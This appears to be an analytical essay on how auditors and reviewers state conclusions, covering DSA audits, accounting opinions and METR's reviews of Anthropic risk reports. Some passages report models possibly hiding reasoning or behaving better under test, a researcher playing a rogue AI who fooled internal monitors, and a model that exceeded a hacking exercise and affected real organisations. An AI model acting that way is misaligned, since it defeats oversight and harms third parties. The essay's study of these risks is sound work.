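The auditor then combines these conclusions into an overall opinion on the legal duties, and gives separate opinions on any voluntary codes. The overall opinion is positive only if every conclusion is positive. If any conclusion is negative, the overall opinion is negative. If none is negative but at least one is "positive with comments", the overall opinion is also "positive with comments". An auditor who can't reach a conclusion must explain why, but the regulation provides no label for that outcome. For each obligation, the auditor must also state the criteria and the materiality threshold, in words or numbers. For any conclusion other than plain "positive", the auditor must make recommendations and give a timeframe for carrying them out.

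The regulation has no equivalent of a qualified opinion and no test of pervasiveness. If the imaginary developer's five commitments were DSA obligations, ignoring the release rule all year would make the overall opinion negative. The 11-day lapse involving one model's weights would probably make it negative too. The regulation requires auditors to document non-compliance that lasted only part of the year, but does not specify whether it makes the conclusion negative.

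Combining conclusions in this way also makes a favourable overall opinion very hard to get. A typical platform in Zornetta's data has around 70 applicable obligations. If each had an independent 6 per cent chance of a negative conclusion, only about 1 platform in 75 would avoid a negative overall opinion. That chance would have to fall below 1 per cent for half of platforms to avoid one. Real failures cluster, so the true odds are better, but not by enough to make the overall opinion informative.

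### How the platform audits came out

KPMG, one of the auditing firms, compares the first two rounds of audits in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). It gives the overall results for 2024 as percentages, which work out to the whole numbers below.

| Year of report | Reports | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No overall opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
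| 2024 | 19 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| 2025 | 23 | 1 | 1 | 19 | 2 |

Negative overall opinions fell only from 84 to 83 per cent, while negative conclusions on individual obligations fell from 11 to 6 per cent. Positive conclusions on obligations rose from 72 to 79 per cent, and "positive with comments" fell from 17 to 15 per cent. Compliance seems to have improved, or auditors became more lenient, but someone who read only the overall opinions would have noticed neither. One demanding rule, which requires telling users promptly about decisions on their notices and how to contest them, received a negative conclusion in 43 per cent of the 2025 reports.

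Platforms with very different audit results can also receive the same label. In Zornetta's count for 2024, Google Maps met 70 obligations and partly met 4. Booking.com met 33 and failed 17, and its auditor could not conclude on another 30. Both received a negative overall opinion. Under the accountants' rule, Google Maps would probably have received a qualified opinion and Booking.com an adverse one or a disclaimer, and a customer or regulator would have seen the difference immediately.

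Specialists disagree on the counts. Compact's *From regulation to reality*, an article by KPMG authors, counts 18 of the 19 first-round reports as "negative", combining adverse and qualified opinions. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) refers to two overall disclaimers in one place but elsewhere names three services with a disclaimer or no opinion (AliExpress, Facebook and Instagram). Sources also differ on Wikipedia's audit. Zornetta records full compliance with all 77 applicable obligations, while KPMG found remarks in every report, including Wikipedia's.

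KPMG inferred the only two favourable overall opinions in the 2025 round, for Stripchat and Snapchat, because the auditors had not stated them explicitly. A year after its good result, Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions. This may be partly because its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every obligation within the article. Two designated services, Temu and XNXX, had published no audit report by December 2025.

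The third round is still coming out, so there is no full count for 2026. On 1 December, Scott and Jahangir (2026) noted in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that some documents had yet to appear. They report that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The auditor rejected Pornhub's argument that site-wide age checks would push people towards less safe alternatives.

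An AI product will soon get such an opinion. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so its search function now falls under the audit requirement (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor has a year from then to finish. The first report should be ready around the end of 2027. It will cover ChatGPT's duties as a search engine under the DSA, not whether the underlying model is safe in general.

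### The trouble with "positive with comments"

Under the DSA, "positive with comments" means that the platform complied, so it is not equivalent to a qualified opinion. Accounting firms, which audited 17 of the 19 services in the first round, had to adapt their own categories to accommodate it. The legend in the YouTube audit report published by Google (2024) reads "Partial compliance (negative – except for)", so a qualified conclusion counts as negative. Zornetta's table lists YouTube with three "partly compliant" obligations and none "not compliant", which sounds much better than "negative".

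The category also mixes trivial and serious matters. KPMG found that auditors used it when a platform's controls were weak or poorly documented but direct testing showed that the platform had complied. That use is sensible, but auditors also used it when platforms' benchmarks were ambiguous or impossible to test. If nobody can test a benchmark, it is hard to see how an auditor can be reasonably assured that the platform met it. In the accountants' scheme, an untestable benchmark would point towards a qualified opinion, a disclaimer, or refusing the work until there were usable criteria. In a later study, KPMG found that the duties to assess and reduce risks to society drew some of the most comments, which it attributed to how broadly and subjectively people can interpret them. Those duties are the DSA's closest equivalent to a frontier developer's safety framework.

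Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that the audit criteria are the deeper problem. In auditing Facebook, the accounting firm EY copied the text of the law as its criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where there were any. Under its contract, EY would not provide legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case in which it called one of Facebook's definitions inadequate. An auditor who accepts such definitions is checking whether Facebook complied with its own reading of the law. For example, Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours and "frequently" posting illegal content as at least seven violations in a year, for which the penalty was a 24-hour block.

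The auditors have a reasonable defence. Zornetta points out that the Commission demanded reasonable assurance without supplying benchmarks, and considers this close to impossible to provide. Under the regulation, auditors must also base their criteria on information from the platform. But they may comment on the platform's benchmarks, so an auditor who thinks 72 hours is too slow can say so. FTI Consulting did something similar at X, where it applied published readability tests to decide whether the terms of service were clear.

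Auditors also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions at Facebook because the Commission was investigating them and might hold contrary evidence, although EY also wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. KPMG did the same for six provisions at TikTok. Holznagel sees no legal basis for these gaps, which fall where an audit would be most useful. Holznagel also notes that FTI assessed X's risk management despite an open investigation and found it deficient.

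The PCAOB's rules for financial audits support both sides. Under the rules, uncertainty about the future doesn't excuse an auditor from reaching a conclusion, because the auditor can judge the evidence that exists now. But an auditor may disclaim an opinion when relevant evidence exists and the auditor can't get it, and the Commission's files might be such evidence. Holznagel's case is stronger where the auditor could have gathered its own evidence by testing the platform directly.

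Auditors also responded differently to the same obstacle. In 2025, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because of investigations. KPMG reports that X received a negative overall opinion for the same reason, although none of its individual conclusions was negative. Under the accountants' rule, missing evidence can never produce an adverse opinion, and under the DSA's own rule, a negative overall opinion requires at least one negative conclusion. In the first round, the Commission had not yet published its list of certified bodies for settling disputes out of court, so Zalando's auditor could not test the related provisions and disclaimed a conclusion on them. Other auditors declared such provisions out of scope or gave a positive conclusion.

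For AI audits, the most worrying refusal to give assurance is one made outside these four types of opinion. In the YouTube report, under the heading "Inherent limitations", EY stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. Yet the YouTube report also contains favourable conclusions on duties that depend on how the recommendation algorithm behaves. If an auditor of an AI developer excluded the model in this way, a clean opinion would be close to worthless, so an exclusion that large should change the opinion.

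### Accountants' reports on AI companies

Outside the DSA, accountants who examine technology companies use all four types of opinion. The AICPA's criteria for SOC 2 examinations cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is required, and the company chooses which of the others to include. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

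A Type 2 report includes the accountant's tests and their results as well as the opinion. Suppose the accountant samples 25 people who left the company and finds that 2 kept their passwords for a week too long. If another control would have kept them out, the accountant can report the exception and still give a clean opinion. If nothing else would have stopped them, the opinion may have to be qualified. A clean SOC 2 opinion can therefore come with a page of exceptions, which a careful customer should read. The public usually can't read these reports, which are meant for customers and others who know enough to interpret them.

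SOC 2 criteria also omit much of what people want to know about AI. The 11-day lapse over the model weights is a security failure, so a SOC 2 accountant might well catch it. The examination probably wouldn't cover the ignored release rule, because none of the five subjects concerns whether a model is too dangerous to release. The same developer could legitimately receive a clean SOC 2 report and an adverse opinion on its safety commitments.

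Germany's institute of public auditors, the IDW, published IDW PS 861, a standard for auditing AI systems, in 2023. It builds on ISAE 3000, so the same four categories of opinion apply, and it covers voluntary audits outside the annual accounts. The auditor examines whether an AI system meets requirements on ethics and law, traceability, IT security and performance. As with SOC 2, the client can ask for an opinion on the design of the measures alone or on whether they worked over a period.

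An audit under IDW PS 861 examines the model more directly than one under SOC 2. A bank's loan-scoring system might do well on SOC 2 criteria because it is secure and always available, yet reject good applicants from one district. An IDW PS 861 auditor would have reason to look for that. But the company still describes the system and the measures under audit, much as platforms supply their own benchmarks under the DSA. The standard also covers a single AI system, so an opinion under it wouldn't show whether a frontier developer follows its release rule.

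## How outside reviewers of AI risk reports state their conclusions

A frontier AI developer such as Anthropic writes a risk report arguing that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, and an outside reviewer explains in prose how far it agrees. Accountants and DSA auditors, by contrast, choose from a fixed list of verdicts. METR, a non-profit evaluator, published at least five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed in at least four of them that the risk was low, but its opinion of Anthropic's arguments varied a great deal.

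### A score for every claim

Anthropic's first report concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own because its goals differ from those its developer intended. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of sabotage causing a catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible. METR's outside assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concluded that "catastrophic sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is low".

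METR divided Anthropic's case into 16 claims and asked whether Anthropic had supplied enough information about each, whether its reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. METR agreed with 14 and "mostly" agreed with the other two, which were that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. METR thought the model might have learned in training to recognise tests, or to keep quiet about its aims, without writing out any reasoning about them. METR still accepted the overall conclusion, partly because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much harm.

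A reader can use these scores to find the weak points in the argument. For example, METR agreed that Opus 4 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by poisoning the training data of later models, but complained that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of doing so. An insurer might ignore that gap for Opus 4 and ask about it before covering a more capable model.

METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, much as financial auditors ask managers for written statements. One was that nobody had trained the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic initially replied that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR published the checklist but not the answers. It tried to check the answers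 by interviewing employees and had completed one interview by the time it published.

### The same bottom line with weaker evidence

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though with more reservations than before. It said several of the supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments. Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour had missed some minor instances, and METR worried that the model behaved better when it recognised a test. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

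That last piece of evidence is legitimate, but a board deciding whether to release a model can't have it. It is also weak evidence about rare disasters. A month without a catastrophe has a 99 per cent chance of occurring if the monthly risk is 1 in 100, and a 99.99 per cent chance if the risk is 1 in 10,000, so observing one barely helps distinguish between the two risks. Weeks of heavy use are better evidence that a model doesn't misbehave often and isn't far more capable than the tests suggested.

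In its next review, in May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development in any field. But METR found that "the evidence presented in the report is inadequate to establish this".

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Small samples are a serious problem when everyone gives the reassuring answer, because even if 15 people all answer "no", nearly one in five of their colleagues could plausibly answer "yes". Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before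 automating it fully.

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

METR published two versions of each of its March and May reviews, one on the report as it first received it and one on a revised text. It recommended the first to readers, which suits those who want to know how well the developer reasons before an outsider steps in. Financial auditors instead let the company correct its errors and then give an opinion on the corrected accounts, which suits an investor who only needs the right figures. In May the revisions didn't change the main criticism. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still contains the sentence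 "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

### True claims and supported claims

A claim can be true even if the auditee's evidence doesn't support it, so a reviewer who gives a single verdict leaves either the claim's truth or the strength of the evidence unaddressed. If METR had published only the word "agree" in May, a regulator would have had no reason to examine Anthropic's next risk report more closely. A customer who saw only "inadequate" might have concluded that Opus 4.6 was dangerous, which METR didn't believe.

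For an insurer covering Opus 4.6 for a few months, whether the conclusion is true is nearly all that matters, since poor paperwork doesn't hurt anybody. But when most models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, a developer can reach the right conclusion by almost any method. Suppose a developer always concludes that the risk is low, whatever it finds. If 98 of 100 models are harmless, it is wrong twice. If only 70 of the next 100 are harmless, it is wrong 30 times with the same method. A reviewer who checked only the conclusions would have rated the developer highly until the second group of models.

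The scale METR used in 2025 has no accurate rating for its May finding. On that scale, a problem with the evidence is "critical" only if it makes the reviewer significantly disagree with the developer's main conclusion. A reviewer who finds the evidence far too weak but accepts the conclusion for other reasons has to call the problem "non-critical". A better test would be whether the developer's evidence could justify the conclusion by itself.

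Auditors of larger public companies in the United States give one opinion on the accounts and another on the internal controls meant to keep the accounts accurate. If the controls are seriously flawed but the auditor's extra checks show that the figures are right, the company gets a clean opinion on its accounts and an adverse one on its controls. An AI auditor could likewise give one verdict on a developer's claim and another on the developer's case for it.

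### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They took on the review before Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access.

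Reviewers who have only the developer's own account are much better able to judge whether its argument is coherent than whether its conclusion is true. For example, they can examine how Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports one of its eight main claims, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". The report supports this with four narrower claims, each based on a different kind of evidence, in which the misalignment is only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

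That step can be sound, but only if the four kinds of evidence are largely independent. Suppose a reader starts at 50 per cent, and each "unlikely" claim alone would lower the chance to 25 per cent and each "somewhat unlikely" claim to 40 per cent. If there are two of each and all four are independent, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. If the two "unlikely" claims share a weakness, such as relying on tests that the models can recognise, and so count as only one, it falls to about 13 per cent. A reviewer can question whether the evidence is independent from outside the company. A week after the review, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described METR as questioning the risk report's methodology.

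For its review of 5 November, METR had a private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, although METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but also thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

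The threshold was AI progress at twice the pace it had before AI began to speed it up. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said in August that it had not reached this threshold but was less confident than before. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

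Risk can be low even when a warning threshold has been crossed, since a warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. But a single verdict on the whole section would have been "agree", which would have left out the news about the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading its companion study of research speed at Anthropic, saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Other readers can't fully check that view because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

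METR also disclosed disagreement within its own team. According to Brinsa, most but not all of the team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR added that it wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or three times as fast. An accounting firm normally signs one opinion and keeps its internal arguments private. Reporting the split helps most when an estimate is this close to a threshold, because readers can see that a different team might have placed it on the other side.

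### How the reviews compare with accountants' opinions

The two questions give four possible combinations.

| | Anthropic's evidence supports the claim | Anthropic's evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|
| METR accepts the claim | October 2025; March 2026, less securely | May 2026 |
| METR doubts the claim | None | 5 November 2026, on the warning threshold |

METR agreed in November that the risk was low, which belongs in the top row. But METR had seen so much private evidence by then that its agreement doesn't show how well the published report supports the claim. The review of 20 October used only evidence from Anthropic's report, so it is mainly relevant to the choice of column.

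The empty cell may represent the most dangerous case, a claim that looks well supported but is false, perhaps because a model hid its abilities in every test the developer ran. A reviewer who checks only the developer's reasoning would miss the error.

None of the five reviews fits neatly into the accountants' categories.

| Review | Nearest accounting opinion | Where the fit fails |
|---|---|---|
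| October 2025 | Clean | Accountants have no verdict for "mostly agree" |
| March 2026 | Qualified | Weak tests for misalignment could undermine the whole argument, so the exception isn't confined |
| May 2026 | Clean on the claim, adverse on the case for it | One opinion can't express both |
| 20 October 2026 | Disclaimer on whether the claims are true | A critique of an argument can be useful even if the reviewer gathers no other evidence |
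| 5 November 2026 | Qualified, because of the threshold | METR had ample evidence and still found only that a crossing was plausible |

A more basic obstacle is that accountants need criteria to judge a claim against, and "low risk" doesn't supply any. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. If so, using accountants' labels would make these reviews look more exact than they are. The warning threshold included a number, which gave METR something definite to dispute. Developers who want opinions that outsiders can use should make more claims of that kind.

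### Conclusions in other forms

An assessor can also answer a question of its own instead of reviewing the developer's answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them hard to shut down.

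Splitting the conclusion in this way shows readers what would change it. For example, a more capable model has more means, and better monitoring reduces its opportunity. It also avoids the problem of May 2026, because the developer makes no case to accept or reject. But METR gave one conclusion for four companies and tried not to invite comparisons between them, so a customer can't use that conclusion to choose a supplier.

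A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the role of a rogue AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort (METR, 2026). But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Readers needed both the test result and the conclusion, because the result alone would have alarmed them and the conclusion alone would have hidden how much depends on monitoring a model's reasoning.

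The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has published a result as a count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

A count is easier to check and reuse than the word "low". Nine in 43 is about 21 per cent, and if the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 11 and 35 per cent. But the institute had allowed internet access, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its general releases were off, so the count doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave for customers.

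### Whether companies respond

A conclusion may have little effect unless somebody has to respond to it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The paper classes 211 of these as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and described what might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

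Of these findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. In 154 of those cases, or 86 per cent, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a definite measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company had to link it publicly to the finding. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

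The 154 cases behind the 86 per cent may include flaws that companies fixed quietly, so the figure is not the share of problems that companies ignored. If companies had quietly fixed half of those cases, the share without any fix would be 43 per cent. Nobody outside the companies can tell which figure is closer to the truth, and the Belfer Center researchers conclude only that there is a lack of public evidence that developers respond consistently.

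Reviewers can tell readers about issues that a developer fixed before the final review. In October 2025, METR disclosed that an earlier version of its review had listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, compared with 9 and 3 in the final version. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so the totals don't show exactly how many Anthropic resolved, but they give readers some idea of how much changed.

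After comparing AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, the Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. The DSA already has a similar rule: within a month of receiving its auditor's recommendations, a platform must state in writing what it will do about them and justify any it doesn't follow. An AI auditor could number its findings and require in its contract that the developer answer each one in the published opinion.

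## Pass/fail, several grades or published numbers

METR's reviews use prose, so they can convey that a claim is probably true but poorly supported. A hospital comparing six vendors wants something shorter, such as a pass, a grade or a number. Each of these leaves information out, and the number of categories determines which readers don't get the information they need.

### One pass mark and two buyers

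Suppose AI systems for writing letters come in three equally common kinds, which make a serious mistake in 1, 6 and 20 per cent of letters. A hospital will accept a system that makes serious mistakes in less than 2 per cent of letters, and a retailer will accept one that makes them in less than 10 per cent. Both know how common each kind is, but only an auditor can tell which kind a particular system is.

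| What the auditor publishes | What buyers learn | The hospital buys | The retailer buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, with the mark at 10% | Systems that pass fail 3.5% of the time on average; the rest fail 20% | Nothing | The two better kinds |
| Pass or fail, with the mark at 2% | Systems that pass fail 1% of the time; the rest fail 13% on average | The best kind | Only the best kind |
| Three grades | 1%, 6% or 20% | The best kind | The two better kinds |

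With the mark at 10 per cent, half the systems that pass would suit the hospital, but it can't tell which half, so it rejects them all and the makers of the best systems lose a customer. If the mark is lowered to 2 per cent, the retailer turns down the middle kind, which would have suited it. Three grades work because they put a boundary at each buyer's threshold. A fourth grade would help neither of these buyers, though an insurer that adjusts its premiums could use an exact failure rate.

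Finer grades also require more evidence. An auditor who wants to be 95 per cent sure that a system fails less than 10 per cent of the time needs 29 tests without a failure. For 2 per cent, the auditor needs 149. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time would pass all 149 tests only about 22 per cent of the time, so most systems this good would miss the top grade. If the auditor ran about 1,000 tests and allowed a few failures, roughly four in five of them would earn it. If an auditor can run only 50 tests, a report with three grades would give the hospital a distinction that the evidence can't support.

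### Who gains from a coarse certificate

Certifiers can profit from publishing little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in some markets a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum. Suppose the value of products to buyers is spread evenly from $0 to $100, and only sellers know what each product is worth. The certifier passes nearly everyone. Buyers then pay about $50, the average value, for a certified product and almost nothing for an uncertified one. Every seller will pay a fee of nearly $50 to avoid looking like the worst, even though buyers learn almost nothing from the certificate.

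Lizzeri also finds that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But competition for clients has helped to inflate credit ratings. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds that when sellers can choose how good to make their products, a certifier raises quality, but not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed. Few firms have the skills and access needed to audit AI systems, so a certifier with market power is a realistic worry. The theory is about certifiers that maximise profit, though, so it fits a commercial audit firm better than a non-profit such as METR.

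An auditee that chooses the test can also gain from a coarse result, without hiding or falsifying anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a case and must report the full outcome to a judge. To apply the paper's numbers to an AI company and its customers, suppose 30 of 100 systems are safe, and customers buy a system only if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be safe. They buy nothing if there is no test, and 30 systems if the test is perfect.

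The auditee's favourite test passes all 30 safe systems and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the 60 systems that pass are safe, which is just enough for customers to buy. If the test passed one more unsafe system, customers would stop buying. If it failed a safe one, the auditee would lose a sale for no reason.

Customers in this example know exactly how the test works, and nobody deceives them, but the test doesn't improve their decisions overall. Out of 100 systems, they buy 30 unsafe ones and decide correctly about the other 70, which is the same number they would have got right by refusing every system. With a perfect test, they would have been right about all 100.

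If customers were stricter and required 90 per cent confidence that a passing system is safe, the test that best suits the auditee could pass only about 3 of the unsafe systems. But adding more grades to the same test would not help, because it does not produce the evidence needed to distinguish the 30 unsafe systems that pass from the 30 safe ones. Customers need someone other than the auditee to choose the test, or at least an estimate of how often it passes an unsafe system. The companies that signed the White House accord will write the internal standards for their own controls, so they may have the same kind of influence as the prosecutor.

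### Grades and effort

Coarse grades can also make people work harder. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) find in *Grading exams* that letter grades often motivate students better than exact scores do when the students care mainly about their class rank. Suppose a strong student scores 95 with effort and 85 without, while a weak one scores 70 with effort and 55 without. If the teacher publishes exact scores, the strong student comes first regardless of effort, so neither has a reason to work. If an A starts at 90 and a B at 65, the strong student has to work to stay ahead of a weak student who works, and the weak student can avoid a C by working.

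*Grading exams* concludes that when students' abilities differ widely, the best scheme awards fewer A's than there are top students. It also concludes that fixed standards beat grading on a curve if students' scores are independent of one another. Fixed standards seem even more important for AI safety, because a curve would give an A to the least careless developer even if every developer were careless. The rest of the theory applies less well to AI developers, who care about sales and legal liability as well as rank. A developer that has just reached an A gains nothing from further improvement unless someone publishes more than the grade.

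### When companies can refuse an audit

The best argument for withholding detail applies when certification is voluntary. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, consider a certifier that wants only to inform the public. A mediocre company won't pay for an exact score that reveals its mediocrity, but it may pay for a pass that better companies also receive. With pass/fail grades, the public learns less about each company that applies, but more companies apply.

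In their simplest case, companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own quality and applies only if certification would raise the public's estimate of that quality by more than the cost of applying. Suppose applying costs the equivalent of 40 points.

| What the certifier publishes | Who applies | Typical error in the public's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | The top 20% | 21 points |
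| A pass at 50 or above | The top 50% | 14 points |
| A pass from 40 to 80, and exact scores above that | The top 60% | 10 points |

If auditors publish exact scores, a company that would score 80 gains 40 points by applying, because the public assumes that companies without a score average 40. That is just enough to make it willing to apply. A company at 70 would gain only 30 points, so it doesn't apply. With a pass mark of 50 instead, the company at 70 would gain 50 points and would apply, because companies that pass average 75 and the rest average 25.

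This result depends on the very high cost of 40 points. In this example, exact scores inform the public better than a simple pass when the cost is below about 31 points. At a cost of 10 points, the typical error is under 3 points with exact scores and 14 with a pass mark. The mixed scheme does best at any cost up to 50 points, above which no company would apply. More generally, Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that the best scheme is always either pass/fail or a pass with exact scores at the top. Pass/fail can be best when most companies would score poorly and applying is expensive.

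That result assumes the public expects the same of every company. If it expects more of some than of others, several grades can be best. The LEED label for green buildings has four levels, from Certified to Platinum. A Silver rating might be worth earning for a builder with a poor reputation but not for one with an excellent reputation.

Existing labels fit the theory quite well. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries, and only 5 of them gave exact grades or more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected running cost.

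Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo an audit, so it doesn't need a flattering pass mark to attract them. A voluntary scheme for small developers has more reason to use one. The theory also assumes that companies know their own quality and that the certifier measures it perfectly. Neither assumption is safe for frontier developers, which may sincerely believe that a safeguard works when an expert could defeat it.

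### Restaurant grades

Restaurant inspections offer some of the best evidence on what grades do in practice. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing letter grades for hygiene after a television report showed filthy kitchens. Inspectors gave an A for 90 points or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants that scored below 70 received a card showing their score instead of a letter. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display their cards, while others let owners decide for a time.

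Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, using inspection records and confidential sales tax data. They used the random timing of inspections and the cities' different starting dates to separate the effect of hygiene grade cards from other changes. Compulsory cards raised inspection scores by 4.4 points, or about 5 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene, but customers evidently began to use the grades once they were posted. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at A restaurants and 0.7 per cent at B restaurants, and fell by about 1 per cent at C restaurants.

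It is much less clear whether the grades made anyone healthier. Jin and Leslie famously estimated that compulsory cards cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that the result didn't hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the cards arrived, so illness was already falling. The original method also showed the same "effect" in other southern counties, which hadn't changed their grading.

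In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but acknowledged that the fall in Los Angeles was statistically insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. That comparison seems fairer because those counties went through the same outbreak. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that grades affect customers still stands.

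New York City introduced letter grades in 2010, and the evidence there is mixed too. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) found no discernible reduction in food-borne illness. Firestone and Hedberg later found that salmonella infections fell by 5.3 per cent a year relative to the rest of the state from 2011 to 2015, compared with the five years before (reported in Food Safety News, *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City*, 2018). They had more years of data, but comparing one city with the rest of its state can lead to the same kind of error that misled researchers in Los Angeles.

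Ho also found that a New York restaurant's good score didn't meaningfully predict whether it would be clean at a later inspection. If so, publishing exact scores would only have given customers a more precise version of an unreliable measurement. Grading also diverted inspectors from more serious hazards, because they spent time settling disputes about grades.

An auditor who publishes a failure rate should also state whether it is acceptable, and for which use. *Digitizing Disclosure*, by Dai and Luca, describes a study of restaurant hygiene scores conducted with the city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp. Posting the scores on Yelp cut intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to others. Adding an alert for only the low scorers cut intentions by a further 9 per cent. The alert used the same threshold for a low score, so many customers had probably missed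 the number or not known what to make of it.

### Bunching just above the threshold

A grade boundary also affects graders. San Diego has graded restaurants since 1947, with an A for 90 points or more. In the latest inspections as of November 2011, Ho found 703 establishments with a score of exactly 90 and only two with 89. Of the 8,941 restaurants that received a grade, eight had a B and none had a C. The other 99.9 per cent had an A, so customers could learn almost nothing from the grade.

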